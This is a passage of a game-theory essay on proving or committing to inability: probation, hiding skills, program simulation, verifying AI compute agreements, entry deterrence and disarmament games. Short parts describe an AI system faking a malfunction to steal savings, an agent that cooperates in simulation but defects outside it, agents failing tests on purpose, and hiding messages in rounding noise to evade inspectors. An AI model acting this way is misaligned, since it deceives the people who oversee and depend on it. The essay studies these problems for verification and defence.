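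So far, the incapable agent has lost nothing during probation. Suppose that every agent loses 2 for each round it waits, and that trust is worth 12 to an incapable agent. The incapable agent will then wait only if probation lasts fewer than six rounds. A capable agent now loses 10 a round, so if false trust is worth 40 to it, a probation of more than four rounds deters it. A five-round probation therefore deters the capable agent but not the incapable one. If false trust is worth 400, Column needs more than 40 rounds to deter the capable agent, and the incapable agent will have left long before then.

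In general, let G be the value of false trust to a capable agent, V the value of trust to an incapable one, and k the cost of waiting for a round. Column needs a number of rounds n such that

G/(8 + k) < n < V/k.

Such a number exists only if G/V is below (8 + k)/k. When k is 2, trust must be worth less than five times as much to the impostor as to the honest weak agent. The ratio is only 5 to 3 in the trust game, but it can be much higher. For example, a warehouse owner might earn £50 for storing a painting worth £50,000, so probation would do little to protect the painting.

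Even a probation that works may be wasteful, as schooling can be in Spence's job market. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) discusses the intuitive criterion, a standard method for choosing among equilibria. In Spence's market, this criterion always selects an equilibrium in which the more able workers go to school to set themselves apart, even when less able workers are so rare that both groups would be better off if nobody went. Zeng proposes a different criterion that selects the equilibrium without schooling in such cases.

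The trust game gives a similar result. If 99 Rows in 100 are incapable, Column gets 2.96 on average by engaging with every Row, and 2.97 by engaging only with incapable ones. Probation would therefore benefit Column very little, while every honest Row would have to wait. Column might still insist on it, since the wait does not hurt Column.

### Keeping up the act

An agent that pretends to be unable to do something must hide its ability whenever others are watching and the ability would be useful, because a single visible success would reveal it. The more often others observe the agent, the less it can use the ability, but acquiring the ability still takes just as many resources. An agent that expects to need a reputation for weakness may therefore be better off never acquiring the ability.

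Suppose a skill costs 100 to learn and then earns 8 in each of 20 situations. Others observe half of these situations. Let T be the value of being trusted as someone who lacks the skill.

| What the agent does | Earnings from the skill | Cost of learning | Total, including trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the skill and uses it openly | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| Learns the skill and hides it when observed | 80 | 100 | T − 20 |
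| Never learns the skill | 0 | 0 | T |

Learning the skill and hiding it is worse than never learning it, however much trust is worth, unless at least 13 of the 20 situations are unobserved. An agent that already has the skill has spent the 100 it takes to learn it, so it should hide the skill if T is above 80. People who feign weakness are therefore likely to have acquired their ability for some other reason, or before they knew they would need to hide it.

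The argument assumes that trust is worth the same with or without the skill. This is reasonable for an employee who hides a talent for organising meetings to avoid having to organise them, but not for a burglar who hides his skill with locks until he is alone in the house. The argument is therefore least reassuring to an observer where hidden ability is most dangerous. For example, if the skill would bring an extra 40 once others trusted the agent, learning and hiding it would be worth T + 20, which is more than never learning it would be worth.

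Observers' initial beliefs also matter. Someone who has seen little of an agent will tend to assume that it is about average. A very skilled agent among mediocre ones may therefore be underestimated without pretending, and may not have to give up much to stay underestimated.

### Inspecting the means

Column could also look for evidence that does not depend on Row's effort. Ball and Kattwinkel's result assumes that an agent can fail a test on purpose. If agents could not do this, a test could identify those who are unable as easily as those who are able. This would be true even if agents could refuse the test, because the examiner could treat a refusal as a sign of ability.

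A claim of inability is more credible when a test can confirm it without relying on the agent's answers. For example, a man who wants to avoid military service can pretend to be short-sighted by misreading the letters on an eye chart. An instrument that measures how his eye bends light is harder to fool, because the result doesn't depend on what he says he can read. He can refuse the measurement, but the army can treat his refusal as evidence that he is faking.

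One agent can also test another's claim of inability by searching for the means to do the task. Row might hide a key from Column's locksmith, but Row can't make the key disappear by trying less hard. A search can establish inability only if the ability depends on something that the searcher can recognise and that has no substitute. Finding no key in Row's pockets proves little if Row could have left one with a friend or could climb in through a window. Searches are therefore more useful for abilities that need scarce and bulky equipment than for those that need only knowledge.

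### Letting others run the program

A computer program is easier to inspect than a person, because others can copy it and run it to see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what the other will do.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects this and walks away. Bobble then shares some of the source code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system and find out which instruction it has. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, with Alice's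 first, are:

| | Bobble's system cooperates | Bobble's system defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it without simulating | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Simulation does not guarantee cooperation. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and Bobble would then gain by defecting. In one equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without simulating, while Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Defecting earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, the same as cooperating. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 in 7 per cent of cases, an average of $7,000, which equals its cost. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. But the old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating, also remains.

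If the cost of simulation falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble now defects only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. If simulation costs more than $20,000, it no longer helps, and Alice does better to walk away.

Kovařík and colleagues prove three main results about games in which one player can simulate the other. If simulating only slightly reduces the simulating player's payoff, most games become easier to solve, because one can find every equilibrium of a game without tied payoffs in time proportional to the size of its payoff table. If the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulating player doesn't trust the other, and the reduction is small enough, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without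 it. In some other games, however, simulation leaves both players worse off.

Openness to simulation helps when it shows that an agent is harmless, but it can also leave the agent defenceless. In one example, a business venture would earn two partners 100 each. One partner keeps her share in an account with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities, and a wrong guess would land him in jail, a loss of 999. He therefore doesn't try, and the venture goes ahead. If he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would know it and steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to join him, and both would lose the profit.

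Simulation shows what a program will do rather than what it can do. The difference is small for a fixed program in a known situation, since it can't act differently there unless someone alters it. The difference is larger if the simulation covers only some of the situations the program will meet. Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulation is perfectly reliable, but warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction. If it can tell them apart, it may cooperate in the simulation and defect outside it, just as an able agent may fail a test on purpose.

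### Counting computer chips

Researchers in AI governance have recently tried to find ways to show that a country or company lacks the computing power to train certain AI models. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, and skill can't fully make up for a lack of them. If rival states agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was keeping to the limit.

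*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how states might provide such evidence. Inspectors would locate the chips, rule out facilities that could not do a large training run, and check that the rest are not doing one. For these checks, a data centre could record what its chips do and show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 90 days, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run would take 3 million. If inspectors can account for 20 million, the remaining 1.6 million are not enough.

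Scher and Thiergart also discuss limiting the chips themselves. Chips training a model together have to exchange a lot of data, while chips running a finished model to answer questions in text need to send out very little. Inspectors could therefore let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The owner could still run a finished model efficiently but could not efficiently combine many such groups for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not access to the owner's code.

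Inspections can expose trade secrets, much as simulation exposed the password. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short string that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes. Later, the inspector could pick some and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspector. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching this. The owner could also monitor the line to the inspector to make sure it carried only hashes.

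This is a design for a device rather than a test of one, and it assumes that someone is physically guarding the building against secret connections. The device is meant to stop the results of a forbidden program from leaving the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the owner from running the program.

The inspector also needs to know that the declared program produced the declared output. The inspector can run the program again, but the same AI model can give slightly different results each time because of rounding. A dishonest owner could hide messages or extra computation in these differences and blame them on rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, the same software and settings, and the same number of requests processed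 together. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so an inspector would not need identical hardware. If the owner reports the conditions of each run, the inspector can check whether the output matches exactly. This reduces the risk, raised by Kovařík and colleagues, that an owner shows one program and runs another, at least on hardware the inspector knows about.

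All these checks apply only to chips the inspector knows about. The owner may have others elsewhere, just as Row may have a second key. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips is the part of verification that would fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
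| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found all the facilities above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They caution that this is a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the study covered facilities that nobody was trying to hide. They conclude that if a state were concealing its chips, nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

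Inspectors could also start from the total number of chips in existence. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips and their key components, so inspectors could in principle track every new chip from the factory. Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres. The evidence is incomplete for chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden facility, but the limit is far too high to show that a state cannot carry out a large training run.

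The number of chips a state would need is also falling. Better algorithms reduce the computing power required for a given level of ability, and newer training methods let scattered groups of chips work together over slow connections. Scher and Thiergart warn that facilities with as few as 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run. A stock of chips too small to be dangerous today might therefore become dangerous in a few years, even if its owner acquires no more.

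## How does giving up a capability work as a commitment?

An agent that has a dangerous ability can't honestly claim to lack it, but it can give the ability up in a way that others can see and that is hard to undo. Economists have studied how much to give up in markets where a small firm faces a large one. Computer scientists have studied the order in which two agents that threaten each other should give up abilities, and political scientists have studied what others can learn about a state's aims from its arms cuts.

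### Staying small to avoid a price war

When a newcomer enters a market that one company has to itself, that company, the incumbent, can usually ruin the newcomer by matching its prices. Gelman and Salop (1982), in *Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars*, worked out when the incumbent would rather leave the newcomer alone. A price cut costs the incumbent money on every customer it already has. They called the newcomer's strategy judo economics because it uses the incumbent's size against it in this way.

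In the model, the entrant first sets a price and a capacity (the most it can sell) and can't change either afterwards. The incumbent sees both and then sets a single price for all its customers. Customers buy from whichever firm is cheaper, and from the incumbent if the prices are equal. If the entrant could supply the whole market, the incumbent would lose every customer by charging more. It would therefore match any price above its own costs, and the entrant would sell nothing. An entrant without lower costs foresees this and stays out.

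A limited capacity gives the incumbent a reason to choose differently. Let D(p) be the quantity that customers buy at price p, and c the incumbent's cost per unit. The entrant has price p₂ and capacity k. If the incumbent matches, it keeps all the customers and earns (p₂ − c)D(p₂). It can also accommodate the entrant, which means letting it sell out and charging everyone else a higher price, p₁. Assuming that the customers who value the product most get the entrant's cheap units, the incumbent accommodates if

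max (p₁ − c)(D(p₁) − k) ≥ (p₂ − c)D(p₂),

where the maximum is over the incumbent's own price. The entrant can meet this condition by lowering its capacity or its price. A lower capacity makes accommodation less painful, because the incumbent loses fewer customers. A lower price makes matching more painful, because the incumbent would have to offer that price to everyone.

Take a market where D(p) = 1 − p and neither firm has any costs. Alone, the incumbent charges 0.5, sells 0.5 and earns 0.25. If it accommodates an entrant of capacity k, its best price is (1 − k)/2 and it earns (1 − k)²/4. If it matches, it earns p₂(1 − p₂). The highest price that the incumbent will tolerate makes these two amounts equal:

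p₂ = [1 − √(1 − (1 − k)²)]/2.

The entrant earns this price times k.

| Entrant's capacity | Highest price the incumbent tolerates | Entrant earns | Incumbent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.282 | 0.028 | 0.203 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.293 | 0.146 | 0.043 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 1 (the whole market) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entrant earns the most, about 0.043, with a capacity of 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.293) and a price of half that. With unlimited capacity, it would earn nothing. The incumbent lowers its price from 0.5 to about 0.354 and earns 0.125, half its earlier profit. It accepts this because a price war would earn it no more. If the entrant kept its price and built slightly more capacity, the incumbent would match the price and the entrant would lose all its sales.

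Customers who value the product most may not get the cheap units. Gelman and Salop think it is more realistic to assume that the entrant serves willing customers at random. In the same market, the incumbent then keeps its price at 0.5, and the entrant does best with a capacity of about 0.427, still at a price of 0.146. The entrant earns 0.0625, and the incumbent again earns 0.125.

A small entrant can still be hostile. Gelman and Salop describe an entrant that sells transferable coupons for its cheap output. If the entrant's costs are higher than the incumbent's, the incumbent does best to honour the coupons itself, and the entrant makes money without producing anything. Gelman and Salop compare this to blackmail, since the incumbent is in effect paying the entrant not to spoil the market. The incumbent can tolerate this because it knows the most the entrant can take.

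The incumbent may be wrong to believe that the entrant's capacity is limited. Gelman and Salop warn that an entrant might add capacity secretly or buy extra output from subcontractors. In the example, an entrant with hidden capacity could wait for the incumbent to set its price at 0.354 and then serve the whole market at 0.146. It would earn 0.125, almost three times what it earns by staying small, and the incumbent would earn nothing until it reacted. An incumbent that suspects this will match the entrant's price from the start, which also ruins an entrant that really is small.

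They suggest that designing a product to appeal to only some customers is a more credible limit. A firm can often add capacity quietly and in small amounts, but broadening a product's appeal may take new machinery and a new advertising campaign. However, Boccard and Wauthy (2009), in *Entry accommodation under multiple commitment strategies*, modelled an entrant that can commit to both a capacity and a level of quality. They found that limiting capacity is the more effective way to get the incumbent to tolerate entry, and that the entrant tends to rely on it alone. But their model assumes that the commitment to a capacity is binding, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden capacity.

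The evidence from real markets is anecdotal and mixed. In 1978, TWA wanted to cut its coach fare between Chicago and Los Angeles. It told the regulator and its rivals that it would also reduce the number of seats, so demand for rivals' flights would rise. Continental Airlines protested that it would have to match the fare anyway. In the winter of 1981–82, Continental, now the small competitor, cut fares on its one-stop flights across the country, and rivals matched them even on their non-stop flights. A Continental spokesman argued that retaliation made no sense for rivals, given Continental's few seats and deep discounts. Gelman and Salop acknowledge that their model didn't predict this. The rivals may have wanted to discourage later price cuts, a motive that a model of a single encounter leaves out.

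*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) gives a more general account of when a firm benefits from being weaker. It depends on how rivals would respond to an investment that makes the firm a tougher competitor. If they would cut their prices, the firm may do better to invest less and look harmless, which is the puppy-dog ploy. If they would retreat or stay out, the firm should invest heavily, as a "top dog". The judo entrant is a puppy dog, because the incumbent answers a big entrant with a price war and a small one with a high price. (The teaching notes *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* put small-scale entry under "fat cat" instead, apparently because they treat the small entry as the investment, rather than the capacity that the firm doesn't build.)

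### Taking turns to disarm

The judo entrant limits itself without asking for a similar limit in return. When two agents can each hurt the other, both may have to give something up, and whoever goes first is exposed until the other follows. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) study this by adding a stage before an ordinary game. In this stage, the players take turns permanently removing some of their own strategies. When one removes nothing, they play the game with the remaining strategies.

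Giving up the ability to defect doesn't help in the usual Prisoners' Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If Row removes Defect, Column does better by keeping Defect and using it, which gets Column 4 instead of 3. Row foresees this and so keeps Defect too.

Deng and Conitzer show that a third strategy, which they call Painful, can make cooperation possible even though neither player would choose Painful in the original game. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first.

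| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Without disarmament, both players defect and get 1. Suppose Row removes Defect. If Column keeps Defect, it will play it, and Row will respond with Painful, which gives Row 0.5 instead of the 0 it would get from cooperating. Column would then get only 0.5. If Column also removes Defect, each player's best choice is to cooperate whatever the other does, and both get 3. Column therefore disarms too. Row can safely disarm first because it gives up the strategy that threatens Column but keeps one it can use to retaliate.

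In practice, agents give up weapons or other resources more often than single strategies, and losing a weapon rules out every plan that uses it. Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, give an example with two players who each have resources x and y. Using x raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the opponent's by 2. Using y only lowers the opponent's payoff by 2. Without disarmament, both use x and end up with −1. Both can get 0 if the first player gives up x, the second gives up both x and y, and the first then gives up y. If the second player refuses to disarm, the first can use y to hold the second to −1 at best.

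The order in which the players give up resources matters. If the first player gave up x and y together, the second would keep x and use it, gaining 1 while the first player lost 2. The last resource a player gives up should be one they have no reason to use except as a punishment.

Checking a proposed schedule is fairly easy. At every step, the player whose turn it is must be unable to guarantee itself more by stopping there than it will get at the end. If the schedule passes this test, the players can sustain it by threatening to punish anyone who stops early. Finding a schedule is much harder. Deng and Conitzer proved that deciding whether any schedule leads to a desired outcome is NP-complete, even if the players have only three turns between them. This means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every large case. This is a worst-case result, and small games like those above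 are easy to solve by hand. But two sides with large and varied arsenals could fail to find a safe disarmament schedule even though one exists.

### Disarming a little at a time

Disarmament becomes easier to arrange when the players can do it gradually. Suppose each player in the ordinary Prisoners' Dilemma can put a ceiling on the probability with which it can defect. Deng and Conitzer note that the ceiling can also represent the share of its resources that a player can devote to an attack. If Row's ceiling is p and Column's is q, and both defect as much as they can, Row gets 3 + p − 3q and Column gets 3 + q − 3p. When a player lowers its ceiling, its own payoff falls by the same amount and the other player's rises by three times as much.

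| Step | Row's ceiling | Column's ceiling | Row gets if they stop here | Column gets if they stop here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row halves its ceiling | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Column halves its ceiling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Row halves again | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Column halves again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the process continues, both payoffs approach 3. After Row's first cut, Column could stop and take 2.5, but it can expect nearly 3 by continuing. If Row had lowered its ceiling to 0 in its first cut, Column could have stopped and taken 4. Column gets exactly 3 by stopping when Row's ceiling is a third, so Row's first cut must not take the ceiling below that.

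The players also must not know which cut will be the last. Whoever makes the last cut is worse off and gets nothing in return, so that player would refuse. Knowing this, the other player would refuse to make the cut before it, and so on back to the first. Deng and Conitzer's solution is to end disarmament at random, with some chance of stopping after each cut. With the payoffs above, halving works as long as that chance is no more than one in three.

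Deng and Conitzer generalise this into a folk theorem, named after a similar result for repeated games. For any pair of payoffs that the players could reach in the original game and that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, gradual disarmament has an equilibrium in which each gets at least that much. The exact result may need infinitely many steps, but the players can come close in a moderate number. Their second paper proves a similar theorem, for any number of players, when resources can be given up in fractions.

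The theorem shows that mutual disarmament is possible, not that it will happen. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody disarms, because a player who expects the other to do nothing has no reason to start. Deng and Conitzer think players would choose the better equilibrium if they could find it. That seems reasonable for two companies whose lawyers can meet, but less so for states that barely communicate.

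### Promises that others can check afterwards

All of this assumes that the players know how a game will end after they disarm. But many games have several equilibria, and the players may disagree about which one they are likely to reach. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for disarmament that helps whichever equilibrium the players reach. They call a change to a game a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before and could leave someone better off.

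In their example, Alice, who is a contract lawyer, negotiates with Bob, who isn't. Each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice can also hide loopholes in the contract, and Bob can insist on a simple contract to limit the damage. Simple contracts are less flexible, which makes them worse for both. Alice always gains from loopholes, so Bob expects them and insists on simplicity. The table shows the payoffs for four of the nine combinations of demands, with Alice's listed first.

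| Alice's demand, Bob's demand | Loopholes, simple contract | No loopholes, flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Medium, medium | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| High, low | 6, 2 | 7, 3 |
| High, high | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Alice credibly promises to leave out loopholes, Bob no longer needs a simple contract. Both players then get exactly 1 more than before in each of the nine combinations. They may still end up with a poor deal, but it will be better than the one they would otherwise have reached. This conclusion assumes only that Alice and Bob avoid options that are always worse for them, and that they bargain the same way when every payoff rises by the same amount, so it doesn't require predicting how the bargaining will go.

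Alice can still write loopholes, which would gain her up to 3 with a flexible contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine that she makes the promise in front of friends she shares with Bob, whose disapproval would hurt her more than the loopholes would help her. They call this kind of commitment ex post verifiable, meaning that others can detect a breach by watching what the agent does. This avoids much of the difficulty of proving an inability, because Bob only needs someone to read the contract and doesn't have to establish what Alice is capable of. However, a court can punish Alice for a loophole, or her reputation can suffer, only after she has written it. The threat of later punishment offers little protection against an agent whose first breach would destroy the person it betrays.

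Working out which promises help is again hard in general. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that deciding whether any disarmament would be a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, even with two players, only one of whom may disarm. Checking a particular proposal is also hard, unlike checking a schedule in Deng and Conitzer's games. It is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the labels on their points. There is no known polynomial-time method for this problem, though most computer scientists believe it is easier than the NP-complete problems. Checking is hard because one has to match the outcomes of the game before and after disarmament, and a large game offers many ways to match them. In Alice's case the match is obvious, since the demands stay the same.

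### What an arms cut reveals about motives

In the games so far, everyone knows what the players want, but states often don't know this about each other. A government that sees a neighbour arming can't tell whether the neighbour is planning an attack or is afraid of one. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) studies how a peaceful state could show that it is peaceful, treating reassurance as a costly signal. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

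An example with invented numbers shows what this condition involves. State A is either peaceful or expansionist, and it can give up a share s of its offensive weapons. State B is hostile with probability 0.2. If B is hostile, it takes advantage of the cut, which costs A 20s whatever A's type. If B is friendly, the cut persuades it to lower its guard. A peaceful A then gains 4 from cooperation. An expansionist A attacks and gains 6(1 − s), because it has fewer weapons left to attack with. If A makes no cut, it gains nothing. The expected gains from making the cut are:

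- peaceful: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20s = 3.2 − 4s
- expansionist: 0.8 × 6(1 − s) − 0.2 × 20s = 4.8 − 8.8s

A peaceful state will risk any cut below 80 per cent, but an expansionist state will imitate a cut only if it is below about 55 per cent. A cut between these two figures therefore shows that A is peaceful. A smaller cut doesn't show which type A is, since both types would make it.

The cut works as a signal only because it removes A's option to attack. If A instead did something equally risky that left this option intact, such as giving B a list of its own weak points, the peaceful state would still expect 3.2 − 4s, but the expansionist would now expect 4.8 − 4s. The expansionist would accept a larger risk because it gains more from betrayal than a peaceful state gains from cooperation, so no level of risk would deter it without also deterring the peaceful state. Giving up offensive weapons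 is different because the expansionist wanted B's trust in order to attack, and the cut removes that option.

A 60 per cent cut also gives B some protection if it has misread A's motives, because it reduces A's gain from an attack from 6 to 2.4. A signal that only revealed motives would give B no protection if B misread it or if A's government later changed its mind.

How much a state reveals by disarming depends on which weapons it gives up. An expansionist state loses almost nothing by scrapping obsolete tanks, so scrapping them reveals little about a state's intentions. A peaceful state loses more than an expansionist one by tearing down border fortifications, which makes this a poor way to tell them apart. The most informative cuts are to modern weapons that are useful for invasion and little else.

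Kydd applies his model to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions. But the Soviet economy was struggling to support the army, so even a hostile government might have wanted to save the money. That makes the cut weaker evidence of peaceful motives, though the withdrawal still moved the tanks further from the border.

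Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a dispute over how often states can reassure each other in this way. Offensive realists argue that states can never be sure of one another's intentions and must assume the worst, so even two peaceful states will end up competing. Others argue that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believed without being too risky to make. In the example, the answer depends on how likely B is to be hostile.

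| Chance that B is hostile | Smallest cut an expansionist won't imitate | Largest cut a peaceful state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 30% |

When B is probably friendly, A has a wide range of convincing cuts. As the risk that B is hostile grows, smaller cuts become convincing, but the largest cut that a peaceful state dares to make shrinks faster. When the risk reaches 0.4, no cut works. With these numbers, neither side of the dispute is right in general, because reassurance is possible at moderate levels of fear but fails at high levels, when the states need it most.

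### Secrecy, reversal and going first

Any of these commitments can fail if an agent secretly keeps what it claims to have given up. How much this matters depends on how much the other agent would lose by being deceived. In the game with the Painful strategy, suppose Column can't be sure that Row really removed Defect. If Column disarms and cooperates, it gets 3 from an honest Row and 0 from a dishonest one. If it stays armed, it gets 0.5 from an honest Row and 1 from a dishonest one. Column should disarm if it thinks the chance that Row is honest is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent, and a rough inspection would be enough to establish that. If Column got −20 instead of 0 when deceived, it would need to be about 89 per cent sure.

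An agent might also give up a capability honestly and take it back later. Deng and Conitzer's players can't do this, and their second paper leaves re-arming, along with imperfect observation, for future research. If re-arming were possible in the same game, then once both players had removed Defect, Row could gain 1 by recovering it and defecting while Column cooperates. But if Column notices in time, it can switch to Painful, and Row gets 0.5 instead of the 3 it had. So a commitment can work without being permanent, as long as it takes longer to undo than the other side takes to notice and respond. A state that has melted down its tanks needs years to replace them, while one that has parked them a day's drive from the border could have them back before its neighbour had called up its reserves.

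Even when disarmament is fully visible and irreversible, the side that disarms first may suffer for it. In Deng and Conitzer's games, players address this by disarming in small steps and keeping something to retaliate with until the other side has disarmed. Both remedies make disarming less convincing to an observer who doubts the agent's motives. In the example of the two states, an expansionist state would readily make the same cautious cut of 20 per cent. A weapon that a peaceful state keeps for retaliation may also look much like one that an expansionist state keeps for an attack, unless it is a weapon like y, which gains its owner nothing.

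## Can limited reasoning help an agent to cooperate?

The agents in the earlier examples lacked a key, a weapon or spare capacity. An agent may also lack the computing power, memory or attention needed to cheat at the right moment. Economists call such limits bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term because he wanted economic theory to describe agents with the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. These limits usually make an agent worse at getting what it wants, but in some games they allow cooperation that perfect reasoners can't achieve.

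### A hundred rounds of the Prisoners' Dilemma

Suppose Row and Column play the Prisoners' Dilemma 100 times, and both know the number of rounds. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperated in every round, each would earn 300.

Two players with unlimited reasoning earn only 100 each. In round 100, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, and no later round allows retaliation, so both defect. Nothing that happens in round 99 can change this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to round 98 and so on back to the first round. In every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone) of this game, both players defect in all 100 rounds.

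This result assumes that the players can choose any strategy. A strategy has to give a move for every possible history, so a game of n rounds has 2^(2ⁿ − 1) strategies, which is 128 for three rounds. For 100 rounds, as Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the number has more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

### Machines that can't count to a hundred

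One way to limit the players is to allow only strategies that a simple machine could carry out. Robert Aumann proposed using finite automata for this. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the machine's next state depends on its present state and the opponent's last move. Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein later made the first two studies of this approach independently, according to *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991).

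For example, a strategy called grim trigger needs two states. The machine starts in the first state, where it cooperates, and stays there as long as the opponent cooperates. If the opponent ever defects, the machine switches to the second state, where it defects for the rest of the game.

A machine with few states can't count very far. To take advantage of a cooperative opponent in the last of 100 rounds, it would have to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, which requires 100 different states. While the opponent keeps cooperating, the machine's next state depends only on its current one, so if it returns to an earlier state before defecting, it repeats the same loop and never defects.

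Suppose both players must use machines with at least 2 but fewer than 100 states, and Column plays grim trigger. Row's machine can't first defect in round 100. If it first defects in round 99, it gets 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating in both rounds for 3 each. If it defects earlier, it does worse. Row therefore can't do better than grim trigger, and if Row plays it too, both earn 300. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the same condition for a game of N rounds, where cooperation is an equilibrium if the machines have at least 2 and fewer than N states.

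The strategy has to suit the payoffs. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, also needs two states, but it is too forgiving with these payoffs. A machine with 50 states could count to 50, defect, and start again, defecting in rounds 50 and 100. It would gain 2 from the first defection, then lose 3 when tit-for-tat retaliated. It would gain another 2 from the second defection, with no retaliation, for a total of 301 instead of the 300 it would get by always cooperating. Grim trigger prevents this because it never cooperates again after the first defection.

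A machine can also be too simple to cooperate. A machine with one state must either always cooperate or always defect, and always defecting gives it a higher payoff. It needs a second state to retaliate. With more states, the limit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Constant defection remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a machine that always defects can do no better than defect too.

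### How tight does the limit have to be?

Surprisingly, cooperation can survive even when both machines have far more states than they need to count the rounds. Neyman proved this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Let T be the number of rounds, and m₁ and m₂ the numbers of states the two players may use. For any positive whole number k, there is a length T₀ such that, if T ≥ T₀ and

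T^(1/k) ≤ min(m₁, m₂) ≤ max(m₁, m₂) ≤ T^k,

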